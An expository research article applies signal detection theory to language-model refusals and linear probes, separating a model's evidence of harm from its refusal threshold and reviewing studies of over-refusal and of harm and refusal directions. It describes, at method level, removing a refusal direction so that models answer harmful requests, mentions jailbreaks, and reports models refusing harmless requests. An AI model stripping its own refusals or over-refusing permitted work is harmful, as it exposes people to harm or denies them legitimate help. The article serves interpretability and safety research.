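# Separating evidence from decision threshold in probes of language model internals

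## Sensitivity, criterion and linear probes

Whether a chat assistant built on a large language model refuses a request depends on two quantities. The evidence is how strongly the request indicates harm once the network has processed it, and the decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which the model switches from answering to refusing. The same distinction applies to any two-way response, including a "yes" or "no" to a factual question. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate the two quantities using behaviour alone. Researchers who study neural networks can look for them inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a network computes as it runs. Whether probes can find evidence and threshold as separate things inside a language model is still disputed.

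Suppose two models, A and B, receive the same 1,000 harmful requests, and A refuses 840 while B refuses 500. A may be better at recognising harm, or it may just refuse more readily, since a model that refused everything would score 1,000. To distinguish these explanations, we also need to know how often each model refuses harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports on two models with different safety defences that resisted harmful requests about equally well. On 1,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless, one model refused 99% and the other refused fewer than half.

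### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each case yields a single number, the strength of the evidence. For refusals, that number is how harmful the request appears. Harmful requests score higher on average, but a harmless question about how to kill a Python process can look alarming, and a carefully phrased request for a poison recipe can look innocent. The scores of harmful and harmless requests therefore overlap, so any threshold will put some requests on the wrong side.

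In signal detection terms, refusing a harmful request is a hit and answering one is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and answering one is a correct rejection, a slightly confusing name here because the model has not refused anything. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The miss and correct-rejection rates are 1 − H and 1 − FA, so H and FA are enough to describe all four outcomes.

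Suppose both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, and use that standard deviation as the unit. Put the harmless mean at 0, the harmful mean at d' and the threshold at k. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(H) = d' − k and z(FA) = −k. Subtracting one from the other recovers the distance between the means, and averaging them recovers the place of the threshold:

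d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Sensitivity, d', measures how far apart the two kinds of request lie. The criterion, c, measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If refusal is the positive response, a positive c means a bias against refusing and a negative c means a bias toward it. Conventions for c differ, which makes it harder to compare papers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas above but note that some writers drop the minus sign from c. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from the mean of the noise distribution, so a neutral threshold is d'/2 instead of 0.

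Now give A and B 1,000 harmless requests as well. A refuses 160 and B refuses 23.

| Model | H | FA | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |

The two models separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. B's accuracy is ten points lower only because its threshold for refusing is higher. Stanislaw and Todorov report a similar case from radiology in the 1940s, when specialists classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different thresholds.

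B's threshold is not necessarily a mistake. The best place for a threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and on what each kind of error costs. Rewritten as a distance from the midpoint, Landy's formula for the optimum is

c = (1/d') · ln[(harmless requests per harmful one) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If one request in a hundred is harmful and the two errors are equally bad, a model with d' = 2 does best at c = 2.3, where it refuses only about a tenth of the harmful requests. If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0. Whether a threshold is misplaced therefore depends on what we assume about how common harmful requests are and how bad each error is relative to the other.

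### The ROC curve and its area

Slide the threshold from one end of the evidence scale to the other, plot H against FA at each position, and the result is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Models A and B sit at two points on a single curve. A model with greater sensitivity would sit on a higher one. The area under the curve, AUC, runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and no threshold enters into it. Under the equal-variance assumption the difference between two such scores has mean d' and standard deviation √2, which gives

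AUC = Φ(d'/√2), or equivalently d' = √2 · z(AUC)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the inverse of z. For A and B the AUC is 0.92.

The formula for d' assumes equal variance, and when the variances differ, its result changes with the threshold. Suppose scores for harmless requests have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful ones have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A threshold at 1 gives H = 0.69 and FA = 0.16, so d' = 1.5. Moving the threshold to 2 gives d' = 2.0, an apparent one-third rise in sensitivity with no change in the evidence. The AUC is 0.81 in both cases. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that unequal variance cannot be detected from a single pair of rates. That takes graded responses, which supply several points on the ROC curve. Refusals are all-or-nothing, which is one practical reason to look for a graded score inside the network.

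### What refusals show about current models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to 13 models. They held the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. The models differed greatly in both d' and c, but changing the prompt mostly changed c. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models showed the same ordering. More explicit wording, with a default for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' went from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Some kinds of prompt did affect d', but the effect was smaller and its direction varied between models.

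*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found that refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with compliance rates on harmful ones (r = −0.03). If the models had shared one d' and differed only in threshold, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. So they probably differ in sensitivity too. However, several models complied with almost no harmful requests, which limits how strong a correlation could be.

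A d' computed from refusals reflects the whole path from request to reply. Gupta and Tanwisuth state that it does not directly measure a model's ability to recognise harm. They count a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, so a model that detects harm and redirects the user is scored as a miss. The labels are also noisy. A human rater agreed with the automated judge on 69% of 105 sampled responses from the three proprietary models. Even with perfect labels, refusals would not show whether a network had poor evidence of harm or had excellent evidence but used it badly in producing its output.

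### Tokens, activations and logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding information drawn from earlier positions. These vectors are called activations, and there is one for each token at each layer. Because information flows only forward through the text, only the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

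Before a conversation reaches the network, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each turn begins and ends. A few of these marker tokens sit between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. Because these tokens are the same for every request, any difference in their activations between two requests must come from what the network computed from the earlier text. The reply begins immediately after them, so the same activation vector may contain both evidence about the request and a forming decision.

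After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. For a yes-or-no question, the answer margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If the software always picks the higher-scoring of the two, the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. Because the margin is graded, an experimenter can try other cut-offs and trace a full ROC curve. Refusals are harder to measure this way because they can begin in many ways, so researchers have to choose which opening words to score.

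### Probes and directions

To build a probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled inputs through the model, records the activation h at one layer and one token, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from h. A linear probe computes

s = w · h + b

and predicts the positive class when s is above zero. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and w · h is the input's position along it. The constant b sets the cut-off. In signal detection terms, w defines an evidence scale and b places a threshold on it. The AUC of a probe depends on w alone, whereas its accuracy depends on b as well. The b in question belongs to the probe; the model's own threshold may lie somewhere else entirely.

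Training can choose w in several ways. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the labels most probable. A simpler recipe takes the mean activation of each class and subtracts one from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. It is the best possible linear choice when the activations in each class scatter equally in all directions. Real activations seldom do. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the sensitivity along any direction w is

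d' = w · (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

and the direction that maximises it is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which can point well away from the difference of means. Two researchers with the same data and different recipes can thus report different directions for one property.

High-dimensional vectors are also easy to separate. With 4,000 numbers per activation and 500 training examples, some w will in general split the examples perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Only performance on inputs the probe has not seen counts as evidence. Success there shows that the label, or something that varies with it, is linearly available at that point in the network, but not whether the model uses it.

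### Steering

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction v in its activations. The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and watches how the output changes. If adding v makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, then activity along v can influence refusal.

Steering changes each input's score along any linear scale w by the same amount, α(w · v). Harmful and harmless inputs therefore shift together, and neither the distance between them nor their spread changes. If the rest of the network were linear, steering with a fixed vector would change only the criterion. Because the later layers are not linear, d' may also change, and experiments are needed to check whether it does. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* reports a similar effect in an artificial vision network. Simulated attention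 to a visual feature moved the representations of all stimuli towards the attended category, which in effect lowered the detection threshold, but it also affected sensitivity.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar joint movement in language models. When it steered along several refusal directions, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as steering grew stronger. Moving a threshold across two overlapping distributions produces a similar pattern, because H − FA peaks when the threshold is at the midpoint and vanishes at either extreme. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the experiment used a test set balanced so that both rates began at 0.5, and its curves do not give a d' for ordinary requests.

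### A precedent in the visual system

Neuroscientists have already tried to separate sensitivity from criterion in the monkey brain. In *Neuronal Modulations in Visual Cortex*, Luo and Maunsell (2015) trained two monkeys to report whether a striped patch had changed orientation, and recorded from V4, an area of visual cortex, during the task. In some sessions they varied the reward for hits relative to correct rejections at a given location, which moved the animal's criterion there and left its sensitivity nearly constant. In others they varied the overall reward at one location relative to the other, which moved sensitivity and left the criterion nearly constant. Average firing rates in V4 rose with sensitivity, and an index of the change averaged 0.060 in one monkey and 0.028 in the other. When only the criterion moved, the index was 0.006 and 0.002, not significantly different from zero.

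Lateral prefrontal cortex, which is further from the sensory input, behaved differently. *Attentional Changes in Either Criterion or Sensitivity Are Associated with Robust Modulations* (Luo and Maunsell, 2018) used the same kind of task and found that firing rates there increased both when the monkeys lowered their criterion and when they raised their sensitivity. Largely the same neurons responded to both changes, so one could not tell from a rise in their firing alone which had occurred.

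Some later work supports the V4 result. Ghosh and Maunsell (2021), in *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity*, used larger rewards to raise d' from 2.03 to 3.48 with the criterion near zero, and V4 firing also rose. But Banerjee, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*, note directly contradictory findings about V4 and tentatively attribute them to differences in tasks and rewards.

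Luo and Maunsell also analyzed V4 neurons individually and found that 6.5% changed their firing with the criterion, at a significance level where chance would produce about 1%. Some fired more and others less, so the changes did not show up in the average. A linear probe gives each unit its own positive or negative weight, so it might well have recovered the criterion from V4 even though the area's mean activity showed no trace of it.

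## Why an ordinary probe mixes evidence with the decision

A researcher training a probe can label each request by whether it is harmful or by whether the model refused it. A well-trained assistant refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the two sets of labels are almost the same. A probe trained on either set can succeed by detecting anything that differs between the two groups of requests, including whether the model is about to refuse.

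### Evidence, threshold, decision and answer word

The model computes evidence e about a request and makes a decision by comparing e with its threshold k. It refuses if e > k. The answer word is the token that expresses the decision, and it depends on the question. If the model judges a request harmful, it should answer "yes" to "Is this harmful?" and "no" to "Is this safe?"

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation of accepted requests from that of refused ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) does so for four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The resulting direction tracks the model's decision. Earlier work often took such a direction to represent harmfulness, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. More evidence and a lower threshold can each turn an acceptance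 into a refusal, so one cannot tell from a request's position along the refusal direction which was responsible.

Isolating either the evidence e or the threshold k is hard, because a probe can only learn something that varies across its training examples. If those examples all use the same system prompt and pose the question the same way, k is normally the same for every request. The refused and accepted requests then differ in e and in whatever the network computes after comparing e with k. The threshold could still vary if the model needs less evidence to refuse on some topics than on others, but a probe could then predict it just by detecting the topic.

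The threshold may also be absent from the activations. Suppose a late step of the network computes w · h − k, where k is a constant stored in the weights. Further training could change k, and therefore which requests the model refuses, without changing h for any request.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that behaviour can reveal such a constant. Models judge whether using a tool is wise in a given physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores the evidence for acting from −3 to +3, and the threshold is the score at which a curve fitted to the model's answers crosses 50% "yes". Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. A probe trained on either release under the standard question would have only one of those thresholds to learn from.

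A network could also get the effect of a lower threshold by raising the evidence for every input by the same amount, much as steering with a fixed vector does. There would then be no separate threshold direction to find, because the change would be a shift along the evidence direction.

### How two axes become one direction

Take a network in which separation ought to be easy. Harm and refusal lie on two perpendicular axes of equal strength, given by the unit vectors u and v, and the activation for a request is

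h = y·u + r·v + noise

where y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it accepts. The data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate FA, the harmful requests have mean activation u + H·v and the harmless ones have mean FA·v. The difference is

harm direction = u + (H − FA)·v

The same steps give the refusal direction, with the share of harmful requests among the refused and among the accepted in place of H and FA. When the two error rates are equal, so that H + FA = 1, these shares are again H and FA, and

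refusal direction = v + (H − FA)·u

With ρ = H − FA, the cosine between the two directions is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

| Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | u + 0.96v | v + 0.96u | 0.999 |
| 80% | 20% | u + 0.60v | v + 0.60u | 0.88 |
| 60% | 40% | u + 0.20v | v + 0.20u | 0.38 |
| 50% | 50% | u | v | 0 |

The top row is the realistic one, because the three chat models in Zhao and colleagues' study refused 96% to 100% of the plainly harmful requests in a standard test set. Anyone who measured a cosine of 0.999 on such data could easily conclude that the network has a single axis for harm and refusal, but the network in this example has two axes at right angles.

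The probe could make this mistake and still have high accuracy. Along u + 0.96v, refused harmful requests have an average score of 1.96, and accepted harmless requests have an average of 0. When harm and refusal disagree, the averages are close to the cut-off of 0.98, at 1 for accepted harmful requests and 0.96 for refused harmless ones. With moderate noise, the probe therefore does little better than chance on these cases. But they make up only 2% of the data, so chance performance on them lowers overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

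If the harm and refusal axes differ in strength, the stronger one determines how the probe ranks requests where harm and refusal disagree. For example, after doubling the length of the refusal axis, a probe trained only on harm labels gives refused harmless requests an average score of 3.84 and accepted harmful ones an average of 1. It would then rank requests by refusal rather than harm in the cases where a harm probe is most needed.

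A similar problem occurs with probes for correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Lu recorded activations at the end of the answer, before the model saw the follow-up question, and computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers. Lu then tested the direction from each subject on the other, using only answers where correctness and self-judgement disagreed. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score above right answers that it rejected, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A direction that tracked correctness would have given AUCs below 0.5.

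The covariance correction from the previous section helps only partly. It reduces the weight on the refusal axis because refusal varies a little within each harm class. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 along each axis, the weight on v falls from 0.96 to 0.79.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved more generally that a classifier trained to leave the widest possible margin between two classes can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features already separate the classes perfectly. This happens when the correlated feature also separates the hardest examples, because using it moves those examples further from the boundary. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy on a concept while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with it.

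### The four-cell design

As the bottom row of the table suggests, one remedy is to collect equal numbers of refused harmful, accepted harmful, refused harmless and accepted harmless requests. Harm then does not predict refusal, so each difference of means recovers its own axis. Equivalently, one can take the harmful-minus-harmless difference separately among refused and accepted requests, which cancels whatever refusal adds to the activations, and then average the two differences.

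Lu's algebra shows that if an ordinary data set contains only the cells where the two properties agree, the contrast between those cells is exactly the sum of the two effects. No analysis of those cells alone can separate the two effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Position*, using sentiment and topic as the example. If the two always change together in the available data, a method cannot identify either one separately.

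A good model seldom refuses harmless requests or complies with harmful ones, so examples where harm and refusal disagree are hard to collect. Researchers therefore use jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Zhao and colleagues took their ordinary harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction data set, and the harmless requests that were refused from XSTest, a collection of harmless but alarming prompts. Even with equal numbers of each, the two sets differ in vocabulary, and a probe may separate them by their wording.

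The four-cell design has a deeper problem that better data collection would not fix. It crosses refusal with a harm label, which is different from the model's evidence of harm. Among harmful requests, the ones the model refuses are those that produced more of this evidence.

Take model A from the previous section, with d' = 2 and a threshold at 1, and suppose its network represents nothing except e, on one axis. The comparison with k happens only at the output. The mean evidence in each cell is then:

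| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.29 | 0.48 |
| Harmless | 1.53 | −0.29 |

With equal numbers in each cell, the average difference due to the harm label is 0.76 and the average difference due to refusal is 1.81. Accepted harmful requests lie closer to accepted harmless ones than to refused harmful ones. The network contains no representation of refusal, although these results could easily be read as showing one that outweighs harm. In this case, the angle between the harm and refusal directions reveals the error, because both point along the same axis however carefully the cells are balanced.

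This may explain an odd result from Lu, who used the four cells to derive separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The correctness direction still tended to rank incorrect disputed answers above correct ones in seven of eight tests on held-out questions from the same subject, with AUCs from 0.219 to 0.483. Balancing should have removed the influence of self-judgement if the two properties lay on perpendicular axes. If they share an axis or partly overlap, this result is expected, because rejected answers fall below the model's threshold and endorsed ones above it, whether or not they are correct.

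### Training under one condition and testing under another

Researchers can also keep refusal from helping a harm probe by holding refusal constant during training. They train the probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using only accepted requests, then test the unchanged probe on refused ones. This method, called cross-condition generalisation, comes from neuroscience.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) asked whether neurons represent a variable in an abstract form. Their monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to some images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without any signal. Once the monkeys had experienced the new rules for one image, they often responded correctly to the others the first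 time they reappeared, so they appeared to have learned that there were two contexts. To test whether the neurons represented context abstractly, the researchers trained a linear decoder to identify it in rewarded conditions and tested the decoder on unrewarded ones. They cite studies from 2013 onwards that used similar techniques.

The usual test on held-out trials would have been too easy. Suppose each condition evokes its own random pattern of firing. With enough neurons, a linear decoder trained on all the conditions can separate any grouping of them, and it will work on new trials because the same patterns recur. But a context decoder trained only on rewarded conditions will perform at chance on unrewarded ones, because the patterns within a context share nothing. If the conditions instead form a square, with context along one side and reward along the other, a decoder for either variable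 transfers across values of the other. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe's success on new examples from familiar conditions is similarly weak evidence that the representation is general.

For harm and refusal, successful transfer shows that harmful requests differ from harmless ones in a similar way whether or not the model refuses them, but not that refusal has its own axis. The one-axis network also passes, because harmful requests have more evidence than harmless ones in both columns of the table above. The cut-off does not transfer in that network, though. It is 0.09, halfway between the two accepted cells, and every refused request scores above 1, so the transferred probe labels all of them harmful. Accuracy drops to 50% while the AUC stays above chance, which is a reason to report both.

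A failed transfer is harder to interpret. The model may represent harm along a different direction in requests it refused, or the few harmful requests it didn't refuse may have been too unusual to train a reliable probe on.

### Changing the threshold while the input stays fixed

If a threshold is constant within a condition, the researcher has to create conditions in which it differs. In the prompt, the researcher can state how common harmful requests are, set penalties for the two kinds of error, or tell the model how readily to refuse. The requests stay the same in every condition, so their harmfulness cannot explain differences between conditions. Luo and Maunsell used rewards in much the same way with their monkeys.

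The formula for the best criterion gives the shift an ideal responder would make. With d' = 2, telling the responder that harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by nine to one, instead of being equally common, raises the best c from 0 to 1.1. Making a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss raises it by the same amount. A representation of the threshold should therefore respond similarly to a prompt describing either change, even if the two prompts share few words.

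Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied the idea to declining to answer. They asked models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions at each confidence threshold from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, and told them to abstain when their confidence fell below the threshold. They had already measured each model's confidence in a run without the option to abstain, so this measure of evidence could not reflect the decision to abstain.

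A model may not adopt the threshold stated in its prompt. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Even under the original prompt, a probe could probably have distinguished the 20% condition from the 60% condition, but it would have been detecting a number in the text that hardly affected the model's behaviour.

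This problem affects every manipulation that works through words. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for the same input under different instructions about how to answer. A classifier identified the instruction with an AUC of 0.99 before the model began its response. A probe for "strict" against "lenient" conditions would presumably do as well, even if the activations contained no trace of a threshold.

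The remedy is to write many versions of each instruction and hold some out, so that the probe is tested on wordings it has never seen. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) applies the same principle to a logic task. Each form of argument appears in every subject domain, and the probe is tested on forms absent from its training data. Even the layer is chosen using only the training forms. Jang and colleagues also checked that the directions they found with one set of wordings still worked on another. A harder test for a threshold probe would be to train it on stated base rates and test it on stated costs, since shared vocabulary would then help little.

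Even if a probe passed, it could remain unclear whether an instruction such as "most of these requests are dangerous" had raised the evidence e for every request or lowered the threshold k. Decisions depend only on the difference between e and k, so either change could produce the same decisions. Measuring d' in each condition would not settle the matter, because a uniform shift in evidence leaves d' unchanged. Researchers can still test where in the network the shift appears, but the answer depends partly on what they count as evidence.

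Steering experiments have the same ambiguity. Kumaran and colleagues built a "confidence" direction by comparing trials with a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining to trials with a small gap. They attributed 67.1% of the direction's steering effect to confidence and 26.2% to the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

In a yes-or-no task, a probe may be detecting the word the model is about to produce rather than its judgement about the answer. Reversing the question separates the two, because "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the answer incorrect?" require the same judgement but opposite words.

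Behavioural measures of the threshold need this check as much as probes do, because a measured criterion includes every bias in the response. Dong and colleagues asked their tool questions in the usual form, where "yes" means act, and in reversed forms such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. A preference for the word "no" produces fewer answers that mean act in the usual form and more in the reversed one. If τ is the threshold on the evidence and b is this preference, the measured criteria are τ + b in the usual form and τ − b in the reversed one. Half their sum is τ, and half their difference is b.

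Of the 16 models tested this way, four had a b between +3 and +4 and a τ within one unit of zero. Those four had looked reluctant to act mainly because they were biased towards the word "no". The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction.

Jang and colleagues applied the reversal to probes. A difference-of-means probe trained under "Is the proposed answer correct?" separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.815. If the probe had relied only on the judgement, its AUC should have stayed about the same under "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" If it had relied only on the answer word, and the models had swapped their answers correctly, its AUC should have fallen to about 0.185. It fell to 0.650. A new probe trained under the reversed question reached 0.805, so the judgement could still be decoded and the original probe had been relying partly on something else. The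 original probe did worse where the model had correctly swapped its answers, which suggests that this other signal was associated with the answer word.

The effect of reversing the question also depended on depth. Halfway through the network, the probe scored 0.786 under the original question and 0.783 under the reversed one. At nine tenths of the depth, it scored 0.813 and 0.632. The answer interfered with the probe in late layers, where probes often do best on the original question.

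Zhao and colleagues use a variant for refusals, in which they append "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a request and ask the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", a word that would normally begin a refusal. Steering towards harm should therefore push the reply towards "Certainly", while steering towards refusal should push it towards "No".

Reversing the question removes only the answer word from the comparison. Evidence and decision are still correlated, because a model with strong evidence that an answer is correct will normally also judge it correct. Negated questions are also harder for models to follow. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the models' own answers had an AUC of only 0.665 under the reversed question, so some apparent faults in a probe may come from the model misunderstanding the question.

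### Decodable without being used

Even if a probe passes all these tests and detects only evidence of harm, the model's refusals might depend on other information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Joshi and colleagues explain the causal problem using refusal as an example. A successful probe shows that a layer's activations predict refusal, but an earlier computation might produce both the refusal and the pattern that the probe detects.

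*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model chose the wrong one of several competing values, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, against a chance rate of about 2%. The correct value was clearly still available, but it is less clear how large the model's failure was, because the probe's training included the correct answers for error trials of this kind.

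Learning what refusal depends on requires intervening on a model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests, exchanged parts of their activations, and measured how much of the difference in refusal moved with the exchanged parts. In OLMo-3, a probe decoded moral content with 100% accuracy, but exchanging a broad set of moral directions affected refusal no more than exchanging a single harm direction. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. The causal result comes from 42 pairs in one model, and Llama appeared to use moral content much more broadly.

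Another intervention, *amnesic probing*, deletes a property from the activations to test whether behaviour changes (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). But the direction to delete usually comes from a probe, and Kumar and colleagues show that removing a mixed direction damages the features it was mixed with. In the two-axis network, deleting u + 0.96v leaves refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones at almost the same point, so refusals would probably change whether the later layers relied on u or on v.

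## The view that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that deleting a single direction from a chat model's activations could stop it refusing harmful requests. They found such a direction in each of 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Harmful requests score high along this direction, so later papers often treated it as the model's measure of harm. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that this was a mistake and that chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If they are right, a probe could detect a model's evidence that a request is harmful without also detecting its decision to refuse.

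### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one mean activation from the other at every layer and every template token between the request and the reply. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that worked best in tests on further requests. Removing it had to suppress refusals, adding it had to produce them, and the rest of the model's behaviour had to change as little as possible.

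To remove a direction r of unit length, they subtracted each activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Removing r gives every request a score of zero along r. This destroys sensitivity along r, because the score no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding r instead shifts the criterion, as does steering with any fixed vector.

Removing r made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse ordinary ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

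Adding r may have led to the yoga reply by making the request look dangerous, so that the model refused. Or it may have triggered a refusal directly, and the model then produced the kind of reason that usually accompanies one. The way Arditi and colleagues built the direction doesn't show which explanation is right, because they used harm labels to compute the candidates and refusals to choose among them. They call r a refusal direction because of what it does, and acknowledge that it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

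### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues tried to settle the question by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last template token, just before the reply. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request. When the researchers left out the template tokens after the request, so that the reply began immediately, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seemed to form while the network was processing the template.

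At each position they computed two centres, the mean activation of refused harmful requests and the mean activation of accepted harmless ones. They then gave every other request a score:

s = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, accepted harmless centre)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive s means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful centre. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Their average positions were as follows.

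| Position | Accepted harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Last template token | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness across the layers of all three models. Activations at the end of the template grouped by the model's response, starting in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but only at the last token of the request did activations for both kinds of disputed case group by harmfulness in every model.

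The case for two representations depends on the top row of the table, which is for the last token of the request. In the one-axis network of the previous section, refused harmless requests have more evidence of harm than accepted harmful ones. That network would produce the bottom row without a separate representation of refusal, but it could not produce the top row, where the order is reversed.

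That row has a weakness in its data. The refused harmful requests came from the standard collections AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Under the normal template, the models accepted almost nothing from either, so Zhao and colleagues added requests from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, including some that models often answer. For the earlier position, they could also use requests that a model answered only when the template tokens were missing. The two rows may therefore describe different sets of accepted harmful requests, and those in the top row may lie near the refused harmful centre partly because they came from the same collections as the refused requests.

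The refused harmless requests are more convincing evidence. They all came from XSTest, a collection of alarming but harmless questions, and they fell on different sides at the two positions. Their wording alone cannot explain this change, although the two positions could reflect different aspects of the wording.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions again and report that they are separate in five model families, but only at some depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions nearly coincide in the middle layers and separate in the late ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests, whereas the directions for refusals of harmless requests vary with the task. Their probes distinguished the two kinds of refusal in the early layers.

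### A harm detector for the model's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the last token of the request into a harm detector. They computed new centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, averaged the score over all layers, and labelled a request harmful if the average was above zero. They tested the detector on requests that the model had handled wrongly. Since each test set contains only one class, the two accuracies give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which are enough to calculate d' and c.

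| Model | Refused harmless, labelled harmless | Accepted harmful, labelled harmful | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 93.9% | no finite value | no finite value |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The researchers had selected only requests that the models themselves responded to wrongly, so a d' of 1.0 or 1.5 is substantial information that the responses did not reflect. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, had a d' of −0.3 on the Llama 3 test sets and 0.2 on the Qwen2 ones.

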